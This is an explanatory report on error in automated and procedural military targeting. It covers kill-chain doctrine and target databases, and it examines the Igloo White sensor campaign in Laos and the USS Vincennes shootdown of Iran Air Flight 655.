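# Automated and procedural error in military targeting: the historical cases, including Iraq in 2003

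## How does military targeting work, and where do errors enter?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. Since the 1960s, armed forces have done part of this work with computers, databases and fixed procedures, and some of the resulting errors have killed civilians or friendly troops. The best-documented cases run from the sensor-fed computers of the Vietnam War to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Two come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft and a series of air strikes on Iraqi leaders missed every one of them. Explaining any of these errors requires separating what the machine did, what the stored data contained and what people decided.

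### One building, six steps

The kill chain is soldiers' term for the sequence of steps from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), a polemical essay, traces the phrase to the 1990s and the idea much further back; American forces in the Second World War used "find, fix, fight, finish". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes each of the six steps in the later American version: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

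A hypothetical two-storey concrete building with a walled yard stands at the edge of a town. An intelligence database entry that is some years old lists it as an army vehicle depot.

The find step begins when staff in the air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and runs the air war, put the district on a surveillance plan. A drone then films trucks driving into the yard, and software may mark them in the video. An analyst decides that the trucks deserve a second look, and the building becomes a candidate target.

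In the fix step, the staff turn more sensors on the building and compare the pictures with the database entry. They establish what the building is, which is called positive identification, and exactly where it stands. Italy, in a comment on NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), also places positive identification in this step for targets that come up during operations.

Staff can also check an aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong code, and airliners carry no military code. IFF doesn't work for buildings, so staff identify them from pictures, intercepted signals, informants and files.

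Tracking matters most for moving targets. If the sensors lose a vehicle, the staff may have to fix its position again, or even find it again. The depot will stay where it is, but the people inside may change between the fix and the strike.

Most of the paperwork happens in the target step. A targeteer, a specialist in analysing targets, picks an aim point on the roof, and a weaponeer chooses a bomb and fuse to suit it. Others estimate the harm to people nearby and check the building against the lists of restricted and protected sites. A military lawyer advises, and a commander or a delegate approves. The U.S. Air Force warns that the target step can be the longest of the six.

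In the engage step, staff should confirm once more that the target is hostile before they send the order to the aircrew. A satellite-guided bomb steers to the coordinates it receives and cannot identify what is there.

The last step includes battle damage assessment, a review of what the weapon hit and what effect it had. In *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting* (2025), Major Chance Smith explains that analysts compare data from before and after the strike to judge both the physical damage and the loss of function. Smith also found this assessment weak in successive American air campaigns since 1995, with too few trained analysts and imagery that sometimes came too late.

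### Days or minutes

How much checking a building gets depends largely on when it enters the targeting process. A deliberate target is one that staff select and review before an operation begins. In the American system, planning for such a target usually starts 72 to 96 hours ahead, and the target is then included in an air tasking order, the document that assigns a day's missions. About five of these orders are in progress at any time, with one being carried out and the others being prepared or assessed.

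Targets that appear too late for the order go through dynamic targeting, which may have to finish in minutes. Time-sensitive targets, which a force must strike quickly because they will move or soon pose a danger, often arrive this way, though planners can prepare for some of them well in advance. A dynamic target can also be stationary. If an enemy general's car pulls into the depot's yard at noon, a building that nobody planned to bomb that day becomes an urgent target.

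The steps stay the same at the faster pace, but staff carry them out in parallel and with less detail. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine for all the services, the same standards of rigour apply, though analysts might not describe a dynamic target as fully before the strike. Commanders can also delegate the authority to attack to a lower level. The U.S. Air Force warns that a compressed decision cycle leaves less time for coordination, and it tells commanders to weigh risks including friendly fire and harm to non-combatants. Waiting is also risky if the target is a missile launcher about to fire.

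Deliberate targets are not necessarily safer than dynamic ones. Four days of planning allow a thorough review, but the intelligence under review can be a photograph from years ago, while a dynamic target may be on live video as the bomb falls. The planning time helps only if somebody uses it to look at the target again.

### What the records and checks can catch

Target lists start from a target database, which records sites, their functions and their coordinates. When the U.S. Air Force publication came out, the main American database was the Modernized Integrated Database. Each site gets an identifying number, and analysts attach an electronic folder with imagery, intelligence and legal notes. The Air Force reports that different versions of the database were incompatible, so staff in some regions had to improvise transfers between them. It also warns that muddled numbering can lead to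 targeting errors.

The function of a site is the hardest entry to get right. A camera can show walls, vehicles and a roof, but analysts mostly have to infer what the building is used for, and the Air Force concedes that this can involve speculation. The entry can also go out of date without any visible change. If the army sold a depot to a furniture maker who kept the wall and bought some surplus trucks, the site would look much the same from above.

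The no-strike list is a separate record of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Sites are usually listed for legal reasons, but they can also be listed for policy reasons, so an attack on a listed site does not always break the law, as a comment on NATO doctrine points out. The list can protect only sites that someone has identified and entered. The furniture workshop is not on the list, but its absence does not prove anything about what the building is.

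Target vetting, which checks that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current, is the safeguard best suited to catching the old depot entry, but the 2018 joint doctrine makes it optional. Commanders request it from the intelligence agencies when they see a high risk that analysts have misread a target's function, or when civilians may also use the site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reasonably argue that vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw attention away from the risky ones. But someone has to suspect a problem before requesting vetting, and a building that the database plainly lists as a depot does not look risky. Commanders may also strike a target even when the vetting result is unfavourable.

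Every vetted target also goes through validation, in which the staff ask whether attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A furniture workshop that everyone believes to be an army depot would pass validation just as a real depot would.

The same dependence affects the collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the civilian harm a strike would cause and is usually made with software. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets the policy for these estimates and for the no-strike process. Weapon-effects models use inputs such as the target's size and hardness and the angle at which the bomb falls. According to an assessment quoted in the trade publication Defense Daily, such estimates might be too high in some cases and systematically too low in others. Even a better-calibrated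 estimate would leave out the furniture makers, because an analyst who takes their building for a depot counts civilians in the nearby houses but has no reason to count any inside it.

### Rules, learned models and checklists

Targeting uses several forms of automation, which fail in different ways. A rule-based classifier applies conditions that a person wrote in advance. For example, it might label an object a missile if the object flies above a certain speed, descends at a certain angle and sends no IFF reply. Engineers can read and test such a rule, but it goes wrong in situations its author did not foresee.

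A learned classifier gets its rule from examples rather than from a programmer. Engineers feed a model thousands of labelled images, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Given an image of the yard, it might return "military truck, 0.87". That score reflects how closely the pixels resemble the training images, not an 87 per cent chance that the building belongs to the army. If the training set included few images of surplus army trucks owned by civilians, the model has had little chance to learn the difference. In Maven, the American military's current targeting platform, this type of computer vision and software that combines sensor data detect the targets, according to Artificial Bureaucracy.

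A written procedure can do the same job without a computer. An officer checks on a form that the site is in the target database, that it is not on the no-strike list, and that the damage estimate is below the limit, then sends the folder forward. If the officer may not stop to ask how old the database entry is, the inputs determine the result just as they would in a program. This report therefore counts all three forms as automated or procedural targeting.

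In American doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that nobody should decide on a strike that may kill civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". Artificial Bureaucracy argues that organisations tend towards such processes in practice. In its account, they need people to interpret the rules but cannot easily admit it, so reformers mistake the interpreting for waste and remove it. Only the record of actual cases can test this claim about how staffs behave under pressure.

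### Precision is not identification

The accuracy of a weapon has a standard measure, the circular error probable (CEP): the radius around the aim point within which half of the shots land. If the shots scatter in a bell curve, equally in all directions, the share landing within a distance $r$ of the aim point is

$$1 - 2^{-(r/\mathrm{CEP})^2}$$

CEP measures how far bombs land from the aim point, but not whether the aim point is correct. If bombs with a CEP of 5 metres are aimed at the middle of a roof 20 metres across, about 94 per cent will land within 10 metres of that point. The percentage is the same if the aim point is on the wrong roof, and a more accurate bomb would be more likely to hit the wrong building.

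Analysts can identify the right building and still choose the wrong aim point. Coordinates are measured from a datum, a model of the earth's shape and position, and the same coordinates can mark different spots on different datums. The U.S. Air Force notes that conversion software can prevent most of these errors, but that older and local maps still pose a risk. Errors in height can also make a bomb miss. If the target's height is recorded 20 metres too high, a bomb descending at 45 degrees will pass over the target and land 20 metres beyond it.

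Coordinates can also be accurate when the identification is wrong. Certified analysts may measure the position of the workshop's roof to within a metre or so, and every later user of the folder will see a high-quality aim point, even though the building is a furniture business.

### Six points where error enters

1. Sensing. A camera, radar or microphone misses something, or registers a signal that has an innocent source. The drone over the yard may film the trucks in the morning and leave before the customers arrive.

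2. Classification. The signal is sound, but a person, a rule or a model puts it in the wrong category: furniture lorries become army transport. Where real targets are a small share of everything under observation (a low base rate), even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms.

3. Location. Staff know what they want to hit and have the wrong coordinates for it, through a datum error, a wrong height or a slip in copying.

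4. Stored data. The entry was wrong from the start or has become wrong since. Nobody changed "depot" when the army sold the building.

5. Review. The people who should catch an earlier mistake let it through, for want of time or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. Suppose each reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of spotting a bad entry. Three who work from separate evidence will all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If all three read the same folder, and the folder gives no hint of the sale, the second and third add almost nothing.

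6. Feedback after the strike. Analysts see a collapsed roof where they expected one and record a destroyed depot. The false entry now looks like a success, and whoever relied on the same kind of evidence has no reason to stop.

Most real cases combine several of these errors. The workshop example would require at least an outdated entry, a misreading of the trucks and a review that missed both, and an investigator who stopped after finding one of these would propose the wrong fix. The victims are not always civilians. When an air-defence crew fires on an aircraft from its own side, the errors lie mainly in sensing, classification and the few seconds left for review, and neither a no-strike list nor the vetting of target folders protects the pilot.

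## What did Igloo White's computers get wrong in Laos?

Igloo White was an American programme that used ground sensors and computers to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through southern Laos that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies to the war in South Vietnam. It ran from late 1967 to the end of 1972. Its computers generally did the calculations their operators asked for. The errors came from the data fed into them and, even more, from how the Air Force measured the results.

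The idea for Igloo White came from frustration with the bombing of North Vietnam. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists, to study an electronic barrier instead. Nalty's *The War against Trucks* (2005), an official Air Force history, recounts that they endorsed it but warned that the enemy might trick the sensors or find routes without any, and the North Vietnamese later did both.

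### From a tremor to a bomb

Aircraft dropped the sensors along the roads in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive the fall. Seismic sensors stuck in the ground like darts and detected its vibrations. Acoustic sensors carried microphones, and many hung in the trees by their parachutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) puts the network at some 20,000 sensors. The batteries ran down within weeks, so that is probably the total dropped over the whole programme rather than the number working at once.

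The sensors' signals were too weak to reach the control centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them. At the centre, a unit called Task Force Alpha fed the signals into IBM 360 computers, which held the positions of the sensors and a map of the known roads. When a string of sensors went off, analysts could see where on the trail something was moving. The order and timing of the signals gave its direction and speed.

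Suppose a convoy sets off one sensor and, 48 seconds later, a second one 200 metres away. It is moving at about 15 kilometres an hour, so in 20 minutes it should be 5 kilometres further on. If it speeds up to 18 kilometres an hour or slows to 12, it will be a kilometre from the predicted spot. Aircrews therefore could not aim at a single truck and instead used weapons that covered an area. "We are not bombing a precise point on the ground," Brigadier General William Evans, the Air Force's special assistant for sensors, told reporters in 1971.

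In a technique called Commando Bolt, jets attacked convoys at night by bombing coordinates that analysts had calculated from a sensor string's position. Major General Alton Slay oversaw operations at the Seventh Air Force, the Saigon headquarters that controlled most of the strikes. He later doubted that anyone could prove the technique had destroyed a single truck.

The predictions also shaped the wider campaign. CHECO (2020), a wartime Air Force study that went online decades later, records that in the 1970–71 dry season Task Force Alpha sent the Seventh Air Force target nominations every day, along with forecasts of truck traffic. The Seventh Air Force relied increasingly on those forecasts when it assigned aircraft.

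Analysts still chose which sensors to switch on and judged what the signals meant, and officers decided whether to send aircraft. The crews of AC-130 gunships, the most effective weapon against trucks, mostly found their own targets with onboard equipment.

The programme's yearly cost is less certain than the billion dollars given in Artificial Bureaucracy suggests. McNamara used that figure in 1966 as an estimate for the entire barrier, including a fortified line across South Vietnam that the Marines never completed. Nalty counts $1.68 billion for sensors, computers and other surveillance equipment, $450 million for laser-guided bombs and aircraft modifications, and about $200 million a year in running costs. Elsewhere he writes that operating the system cost at least another $2 billion, which would be at least $400 million a year over five years.

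### Trucks, carts and frogs

A seismic sensor registers how much the ground shakes, which depends on distance as well as weight, so a loaded truck some way off and an ox cart a few metres away can produce the same reading. Later models could store a count of impulses until a controller asked for the total, which saved battery power but made it even harder to tell a truck from a cart. Wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs, also set the sensors off.

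A string of sensors could often distinguish a truck from an ox cart by speed, so Artificial Bureaucracy goes too far in concluding that the system as a whole could not tell them apart. A cart moving at 4 kilometres an hour needs three minutes to cover the 200 metres that the convoy covered in 48 seconds. Some of the newer sensors also combined a seismic detector with a microphone, which analysts could switch on to check for engines.

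These checks helped, but they also had weaknesses. A truck in deep mud might move no faster than a cart. The microphones picked up sounds from every direction, up to a kilometre away, and sometimes radio interference. Colonel Lee Burcham, Task Force Alpha's chief of targeting, recalled that the voices on a tape might belong to the Saigon police or to people at an airbase in Thailand. In 1971 the Air Force tested a sensor that detected the ignition systems of petrol engines. Its readings matched those of neighbouring sensors about 80 per cent of the time, but it missed diesel engines and gave false alarms during lightning.

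The North Vietnamese learned to produce false signals. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they drove animals up the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, since one type of sensor detected people by their sweat and urine. They may also have played recordings of trucks. Nalty describes dummy truck parks with wooden or canvas vehicles, and wrecked trucks with cans of fuel inside, which made the wrecks look newly destroyed when gunfire lit the fuel.

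The stored data had a more serious gap because crews could plant sensors only along roads they knew about, and even at the peak of the bombing the North Vietnamese were building a mile or two of new road a day. The standard charts of southern Laos also contained errors of several thousand metres, which the Air Force began to correct in 1970. Fast jets over defended jungle could not drop every sensor exactly where the planners wanted it, so a sensor's recorded position might be wrong even when its signal was genuine.

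### The truck count

The Seventh Air Force claimed that its campaigns destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks on the trail over four dry seasons. The claims covered air attacks of every kind, and the published figures do not show how many of those attacks began with a sensor detection. The claims for the first three seasons below come from Air & Space Forces Magazine, and most of the other evidence is from Nalty.

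| Dry season | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged | Other evidence from the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | About 6,000 | North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970 |
| 1969–70 | About 10,000 | Over six weeks, dawn photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills |
| 1970–71 | About 20,000 | New criteria took 1,500 trucks off the total |
| 1971–72 | About 10,000, by subtraction | North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972 with tanks that the sensors had missed |

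The photographs are the most direct test, but they show only the minimum number of trucks destroyed. Aircrews may have reported the wrong coordinates, bad weather delayed some of the flights, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle. The other 96 trucks may therefore also have been destroyed. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, airmen blamed the missing wrecks on a creature called the Great Laotian Truck Eater.

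The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) distrusted the claims and, with the Defense Intelligence Agency, developed a formula that cut pilots' claims by 75 per cent. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the discount arbitrary and gives no date for it. The formula would reduce the count to about 5,000 trucks for 1970–71 and 11,500 for all four seasons.

Artificial Bureaucracy also credits the CIA with observing that one year's claims exceeded the number of trucks in all of North Vietnam. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes that remark from Senate subcommittee staff, who relied on an embassy estimate. They were writing about "the last year" in April 1971, before the 1970–71 season had ended, so they cannot have meant that complete season.

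Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, defended the claims as a reasonable basis for discussion. He found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. The figures do not appear to match for 1969–70, when the Air Force claimed about 10,000 trucks and North Vietnam was acquiring fewer than 6,000 a year. Some of the 10,000 were only damaged, and crews could have hit the same truck again after it was repaired. That might reconcile the figures, but it would also mean that the 46,000 claims represented far fewer than 46,000 trucks. The claims were probably much too high, though nobody has established by how much.

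### How the score hid the failures

American patrols could not count wrecks along the trail, so the Air Force judged the campaign largely by the campaign's own reports. During 1969, Air Force analysts tended to compare the number of trucks killed with the number sighted, even though they had detailed figures on North Vietnamese imports.

Suppose crews sight 100 real trucks and destroy 50, which gives a score of 50 per cent. If the enemy also puts out ten decoys and the crews destroy them all, the score rises to 60 out of 110, or about 55 per cent. If another 100 trucks use a road that nobody has found, the score stays the same. This measure therefore made the campaign look more successful when decoys fooled the crews, and it left out any trucks they never saw.

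Contrary evidence did not change the score much either. When the dawn photographs failed to confirm most of the reported kills, the Air Force left its total alone, because there was a plausible excuse for each missing wreck. (Damage assessment was also largely missing from the 2003 strikes on Iraqi leaders.)

Analysts then built other estimates on the truck count. For 1968–69 they assumed that each destroyed truck meant 2.09 tons of lost supplies and each damaged truck 0.52 tons. With 4,356 trucks destroyed and 1,653 damaged, the loss comes to

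$$4{,}356 \times 2.09 + 1{,}653 \times 0.52 \approx 9{,}960 \text{ tons}$$

Cutting the claims by 75 per cent would reduce that loss by about 7,500 tons, or some 44 tons a day over a season of roughly 170 days. The same analysts believed that enemy forces in South Vietnam needed only 43 tons a day. Some of the extra cargo would have stayed in depots or fed the people working on the trail, but an error in the truck count could still change whether the enemy appeared to be running short.

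The casualty estimate was based on even less evidence. Analysts assumed that air attack killed 5 per cent of the soldiers moving south, added deaths calculated from the bombs dropped on trucks, guns and depots, and arrived at a total of 20,723 deaths for the season. Nalty calls this "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics", and the Air Force later abandoned the method.

The CIA called all this a "numbers game" and proposed to judge the bombing by what the enemy could still do in South Vietnam. If communist forces there could fight when they chose, the bombing had at most inconvenienced them, however many trucks it had destroyed. The CIA, the State Department and the Defense Secretary's own office all gave the new Nixon administration pessimistic assessments in 1969, although Artificial Bureaucracy claims that nobody outside the system had the standing to challenge its results.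 The administration sided with the military commanders, whose optimism suited its plan to withdraw American troops under the protection of air power.

The invasion of March 1972 was harder to dismiss. In May, C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, told the service's Pacific commander that "our estimates were in error". He thought the mistake was to assume that the sensors covered the whole road network, when they covered only the part that the Americans had found. He did not blame the sensors themselves. Artificial Bureaucracy quotes the conclusion of Earl Tilford, another Air Force historian, that the Air Force had succeeded "only in fooling itself".

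### What the bombing achieved

Tilford's verdict is probably too harsh on the programme as a whole. The sensors detected tens of thousands of trucks and led aircraft to at least one fuel or ammunition store, which exploded in a cloud 8,000 feet high. Even the Marines acknowledged that the sensors tracked the enemy well around Khe Sanh, a Marine base under siege in early 1968. After the 1968–69 campaign, 73 per cent of the 159 people who answered a Seventh Air Force questionnaire called Task Force Alpha's contribution valuable or highly valuable, though some respondents worked for the task force.

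The effect on supplies is harder to judge. For 1968–69 the Seventh Air Force estimated that only 18 per cent of the cargo entering the trail reached the battlefields of South Vietnam. Thomas Thayer, who had led a Pentagon office that analysed the war, put the share at more than two-thirds. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Air Force's left out supplies stored in depots for later use. Major General George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's own intelligence chief in 1968–69, thought air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's logistics.

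Thayer accepted that the bombing probably limited the fighting in the South, but the limit was high because the communist forces needed so few supplies. Sceptics in 1969 put the requirement at 10 to 15 truckloads a day. Colonel Herman Gilster, a former Air Force operations analyst, made a stronger case for the campaign. He argued that the cargo getting through fell sharply in the last two dry seasons, and that North Vietnam might have invaded in 1972 because its stocks in the South were running down. That is possible, but the sensors missed the build-up before the invasion, so any estimate of what got through is hard to trust.

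The bombing forced the North Vietnamese to drive mostly at night, hide their roads under trellises of branches and keep tens of thousands of people at work on the trail. The bombing made the war slower and harder for them but did not stop it.

### Lao civilians

There seems to be no reliable count of the Lao civilians killed in sensor-directed strikes. The Air Force's casualty formula could not have supplied one, because it covered only soldiers moving south and people who operated or defended the trail.

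Before the trail expanded, the area's inhabitants were mostly hunters and subsistence farmers who burned undergrowth to clear their fields. Nalty writes that Laotians loyal to the government had "presumably fled" the region by the time of the campaign, which leaves open how many others had stayed. Local labourers also worked on the roads. The American embassy in Laos had a say over targets and tried to limit civilian deaths, but in early 1969 it also designated some stretches of road as free-fire zones. Some of the harm may have come after the strikes, because the bomblets from one type of cluster bomb often failed to explode.

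The sensors were little help in telling civilians from combatants. Burcham said that analysts had to be sure they were hearing "North Vietnamese or Lao voices" before an attack, but a Lao voice could belong to a communist soldier, a road worker or a farmer. In 1972, when planners proposed using the sensors to monitor a ceasefire, General Lucius Clay, the Air Force's Pacific commander, doubted that they could distinguish "friendly, enemy, and neutral traffic". The question had rarely arisen during the bombing because the Air Force generally treated traffic on the trail as hostile.

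## Why did air defence crews shoot down two airliners?

An air defence crew has to decide whether almost every aircraft it sees is civilian, and may have only a few minutes to do so. Analysts watching the Ho Chi Minh Trail seldom faced that question about the traffic there. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misidentified Iran Air Flight 655 and shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew misidentified Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and shot it down near Tehran, killing 176.

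Both airliners were on scheduled flights and climbing after takeoff. The computers on the Vincennes recorded the climb correctly, but the crew misreported it. According to Iran, the operator in Tehran relied on a badly misaligned radar.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The fullest account of the first case is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), better known as the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded every track second by second and many of the operators' button presses.

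The Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, in which both sides attacked merchant ships. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter, and at 10:13 local time the Vincennes opened fire on them. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and headed almost straight towards the ship.

Aegis, the combat system, linked the ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. It automatically tracked aircraft and calculated their range, speed and altitude, but it could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and the radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size. People had to identify each aircraft from IFF replies, radio calls, timetables and the way it flew.

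They did this in the combat information centre, a control room where the captain and his senior officers faced four large screens. Each aircraft appeared on these as a symbol with a line for its course and speed. The screens could not show live altitude, so an operator had to select the track and read the altitude off a smaller display at the console.

The table follows the flight minute by minute. Distances are from the Vincennes, in nautical miles of 1.85 kilometres.

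| Local time | Flight 655 | What the crews did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy"; others think they hear reports of Iranian fighters |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The crew challenges an Iranian patrol plane to the west, which answers and promises to stay clear |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew sends Flight 655 its first warning, on the military distress frequency |
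| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The crew tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one man calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire; at least one operator reports a descent |
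| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The frigate USS Sides sends a last warning on the civil distress frequency; more reports of a descent follow |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The Vincennes launches two missiles, and the first hits at 13,500 feet |

Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the working gun pointed at them, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. When the man called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

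### The wrong IFF code

Flight 655 sent a single IFF code, 6760, from take-off until the missile hit, in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. But the sailor in charge of identification reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100. Only military aircraft use Mode II, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100.

Fogarty traced the error to a mismatch between the sailor's screen and his IFF readout. The sailor had selected the aircraft's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen followed the aircraft out to sea, but the readout kept accepting replies from the area around the airfield, because an operator had to move that area by hand. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. Nobody identified that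 aircraft, so this explanation is well supported but unproven.

Aegis itself never attached a Mode II code to the track. Another operator challenged the aircraft again and got only Mode III. But several people had already heard "F-14" over the ship's voice circuits, and someone typed the crew's mistaken identification as a label on the large screen, where it appeared alongside the radar's accurate data.

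The stored information did little to correct them. The timetable on board listed Flight 655 for 09:50, but it left 27 minutes late. The identification operator checked the timetable when the track appeared but did not match the track to the flight. The task force had first sent its ships airline schedules on 28 June, five days earlier. The large screen showed the flight's 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. Flight 655 was well inside the corridor, just over 3 miles from the centre, but Rogers thought this was suspicious because the airliners he had seen before kept to the middle.

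Experience may also have misled the crew, because the aircraft that ships challenged had nearly always been military, even though the region was full of civil traffic. Of the 150 challenges that the task force's ships had issued over the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July, or about 250 a day.

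### Warnings to an unknown aircraft

Flight 655 never answered the radio warnings. Fogarty counted nine, five on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted seven on the military frequency and found that the airliner had no equipment to receive them, according to UPI (1988).

The pilots could have heard the warnings on the civil frequency, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called their failure to monitor it negligent. Fogarty thought they were probably too busy with the climb and two air traffic control centres to listen. ICAO's investigators found the crew properly qualified (ICAO, 1989).

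Even a pilot who was listening might not have known the warnings were for him. The Vincennes addressed its civil warnings to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave a course, speed and position. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988* questions whether the pilots could have realised quickly that these were meant for them. Only the last civil warning, which the Sides sent about a minute before the launch, included the IFF code the pilots had set, 6760. Fogarty later recommended that ships put the IFF code in all such warnings.

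### The descent that never happened

The tapes show Flight 655 climbing continuously from take-off to impact, and the crew of the Sides also saw it climbing. On the Vincennes, the tactical information coordinator, who updated the officers on aircraft, reported over a voice circuit that the plane was descending. He remembered reporting this at 11 miles, again at 9 and possibly at 10. Three other men supported his account, though Crowe could not tell whether they had done so independently. The first report reached the officers only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, and the one at 9 miles came too late to matter.

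Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the discrepancy. They suggested "scenario fulfilment": once the coordinator was certain that an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously fitted the data to what he expected. He testified that he used every break on the circuit to remind his officers of the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Scenario fulfilment is a believable account of his state of mind, but it does not explain where his numbers came from.

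Fogarty offered the simpler possibility that someone had confused range with altitude. The figures fit this well. The coordinator reported the aircraft losing 1,000 feet for every mile it flew, which is exactly the descent listeners would hear if someone read out "11, 10, 9" as miles and they took the numbers as thousands of feet. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

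Range does not explain why some men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty found that altitude on the tapes too, but it was recorded 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreck fell towards the sea. The men had apparently seen a real reading and later remembered it as coming before the launch.

A reused track number might explain some of the other errors. Ships in a group share their radar tracks over a data link, and each track has a number. The Vincennes first reported Flight 655 as track 4474, while the Sides entered it as 4131. *Machine Failing*, an article on software's role in military accidents, summarises a reconstruction from Dotterway's 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. In her account, Aegis may have switched the airliner to 4131 automatically, without alerting the operators. The number 4474 then went to an American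 naval aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have got that of the descending naval aircraft instead of the airliner's.

The tapes give this idea some support. At 10:22 an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds. By then that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Flight 655 was flying at about 360 knots at the time and never went much faster than 385. But two men later remembered its speed as 445 or 450 knots, and the ship's report after the shooting gave 445. The old number may explain the false speed better than it explains the false descent.

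Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft had held the number 4131 at once, but someone could still have asked for the old number. The published timeline lists only one such request, though, and the aircraft it called up was in a completely different direction. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his senior officers selected on their own consoles, so the question will probably stay open.

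### The crew or the interface

The Navy blamed human error under stress. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that nobody had been negligent. General George Crist, the American commander for the region, wanted to censure the captain's chief air defence adviser, who had passed on the false report of a descent without checking it. Crowe recommended against the censure, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed.

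These officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unknown, assumed enemy", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone.

Crist's reading is more convincing than Crowe's, because Rogers was still weighing the evidence when the reports of a descent arrived. He had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because the ship had detected no radar signals from it that would confirm a fighter. Crowe did have a point about the label. An operator applied it as the aircraft crossed the coast, and Flight 655 could hardly lose it without answering the radio.

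*Machine Failing* puts the main cause much earlier, in how the Navy and its contractor RCA developed Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer in the mid-1970s, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. He wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he fought his boss over it. Without that indicator, operators had to work this out in their heads or on scratch paper by comparing altitude readings taken at different times.

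RCA followed a waterfall model, writing a full specification before designing, building and testing the system in sequence. According to Jaffe, the Navy's review of the specification was a meeting of a few hours. By the time sailors could try the system, its basic design was very difficult to change. The General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, criticised the trials because crews could often work out when and from where a test target would appear.

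The IFF error fits this argument well. The sailor selected the right aircraft, but his readout showed a response from a different location, a design flaw that could mislead even a calm operator. Fogarty himself recommended finding a way to make the readout follow the selected track.

The altitude error fits it less well. The adviser didn't need a trend indicator to see that the aircraft was at 12,000 feet, not 7,800. As Crist pointed out, he had the correct figure on the console directly in front of him and did not look. Crowe suggested adding a climbing or descending sign to the large screens, which would still have shown everyone the contradiction, including Rogers, who didn't normally use the small display. So the officers who cleared Aegis of blame also asked for fixes where the crew had gone wrong, and Carlucci promised changes to the displays, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus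 Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported.

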